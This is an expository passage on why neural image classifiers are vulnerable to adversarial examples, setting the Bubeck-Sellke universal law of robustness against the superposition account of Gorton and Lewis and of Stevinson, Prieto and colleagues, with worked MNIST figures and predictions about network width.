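A model can usually fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a model with $p$ parameters brings its mean squared training error down to $\sigma^2-\Delta$, then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

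$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ has nearly the same value at most data points, so the chance that any given function matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can produce roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

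MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. For a network with $p$ parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 4 when $p$ is three million and about 15 when $p$ is 200,000. The theorem leaves out constants, so these figures are meaningful only relative to each other.

In practice, fewer than 47 million parameters are enough. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the number of pixels overstates the dimension of the data, since digits vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimate that a smooth fit takes one to ten million parameters, though they call this comparison highly speculative.

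The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, and the model fits them more closely than the noise level. Without noise, a small model could be both smooth and perfect, as the quadratic network on the concentric spheres can be.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant rarely strays far from its average. Gaussian data and points on a sphere qualify, and so do mixtures of such distributions.
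- The parameters are not extremely large, and the model's output changes smoothly with them.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of data, including sequences whose examples depend on one another, and to models with several outputs. But MNIST has little obvious label noise, and the theorem bounds a function's L2 Lipschitz constant rather than its accuracy under an L-infinity attack. The theorem therefore does not determine how robust a network of a given size will be.

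When the theorem does apply, an optimiser that fits the noise more closely makes a small model steeper. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid this, as it did for the black and white images. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one would not. With about $nd$ parameters, a smooth fit usually exists, and their construction uses radial basis functions:

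$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,g(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)$$

Here $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1, and the training points are at least 1 apart. Like the robust network in Vardi and colleagues' example, this function memorises the training set and returns 0 for most new inputs. A large enough network can fit the data smoothly, but the ordinary loss does not favour a smooth fit over a jagged one that matches the data equally well.

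### Features packed into too few dimensions

The rival account attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. The last layer of a ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions. This works on ordinary images because few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 changes the target's reading by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$. This calculation applies the arithmetic of the 2014 linearity argument inside the network.

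In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarely active. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, although it dipped where the features formed pairs in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in one example, features overlapped about twice as much in the network trained without it. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an informal intuition, that ordinary training minimises average interference and adversarial training minimises the worst case.

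Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct, because they could not adjust superposition in them. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity down into separate features, on ResNet-18 models. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But this result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, since that would leave fewer features to reconstruct.

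Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more cautious claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In their artificial task, each input belongs to one class and counts as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network is linear and has fewer hidden dimensions than classes. If $W_e$ is its first weight matrix and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the output weights of the two classes, the L2 perturbation that best favours class $k$ over class $j$ is proportional to

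$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

Because the classes share dimensions, this also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected in a linear network, where the gradient follows directly from the weights, so the transfer results are more informative. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

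Stevinson and colleagues also controlled superposition in vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier, by inserting a bottleneck (a narrow layer) before the output. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 and other sets of photographs, and successful attacks had the structure the theory predicts.

In the artificial task, the data do not make vulnerability unavoidable. A network with at least as many hidden dimensions as classes could add up the evidence exactly, and an attacker could then change its answer only by changing the correct answer. A better optimiser could not add dimensions to a smaller network. It might find an arrangement with less harmful interference, but the ordinary loss rewards it only for reducing interference on typical inputs. Gorton and Lewis also expect robustness to reduce a network's capacity, because the network would store fewer features.

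The two accounts imply different effects from widening a network. If superposition is the main cause, more dimensions should help even under the ordinary training objective, provided that the network does not fill them with more features. Stevinson and colleagues found that a network may also leave the extra dimensions unused, because weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, can confine it to few dimensions even without a bottleneck. If non-robust features are the main cause, a wider network should remain fragile, because the faint patterns still predict the class. The ordinarily trained WideResNet of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had no robustness despite its size, which fits the second prediction better. However, we cannot tell from its accuracy how many features it had packed into its extra dimensions.
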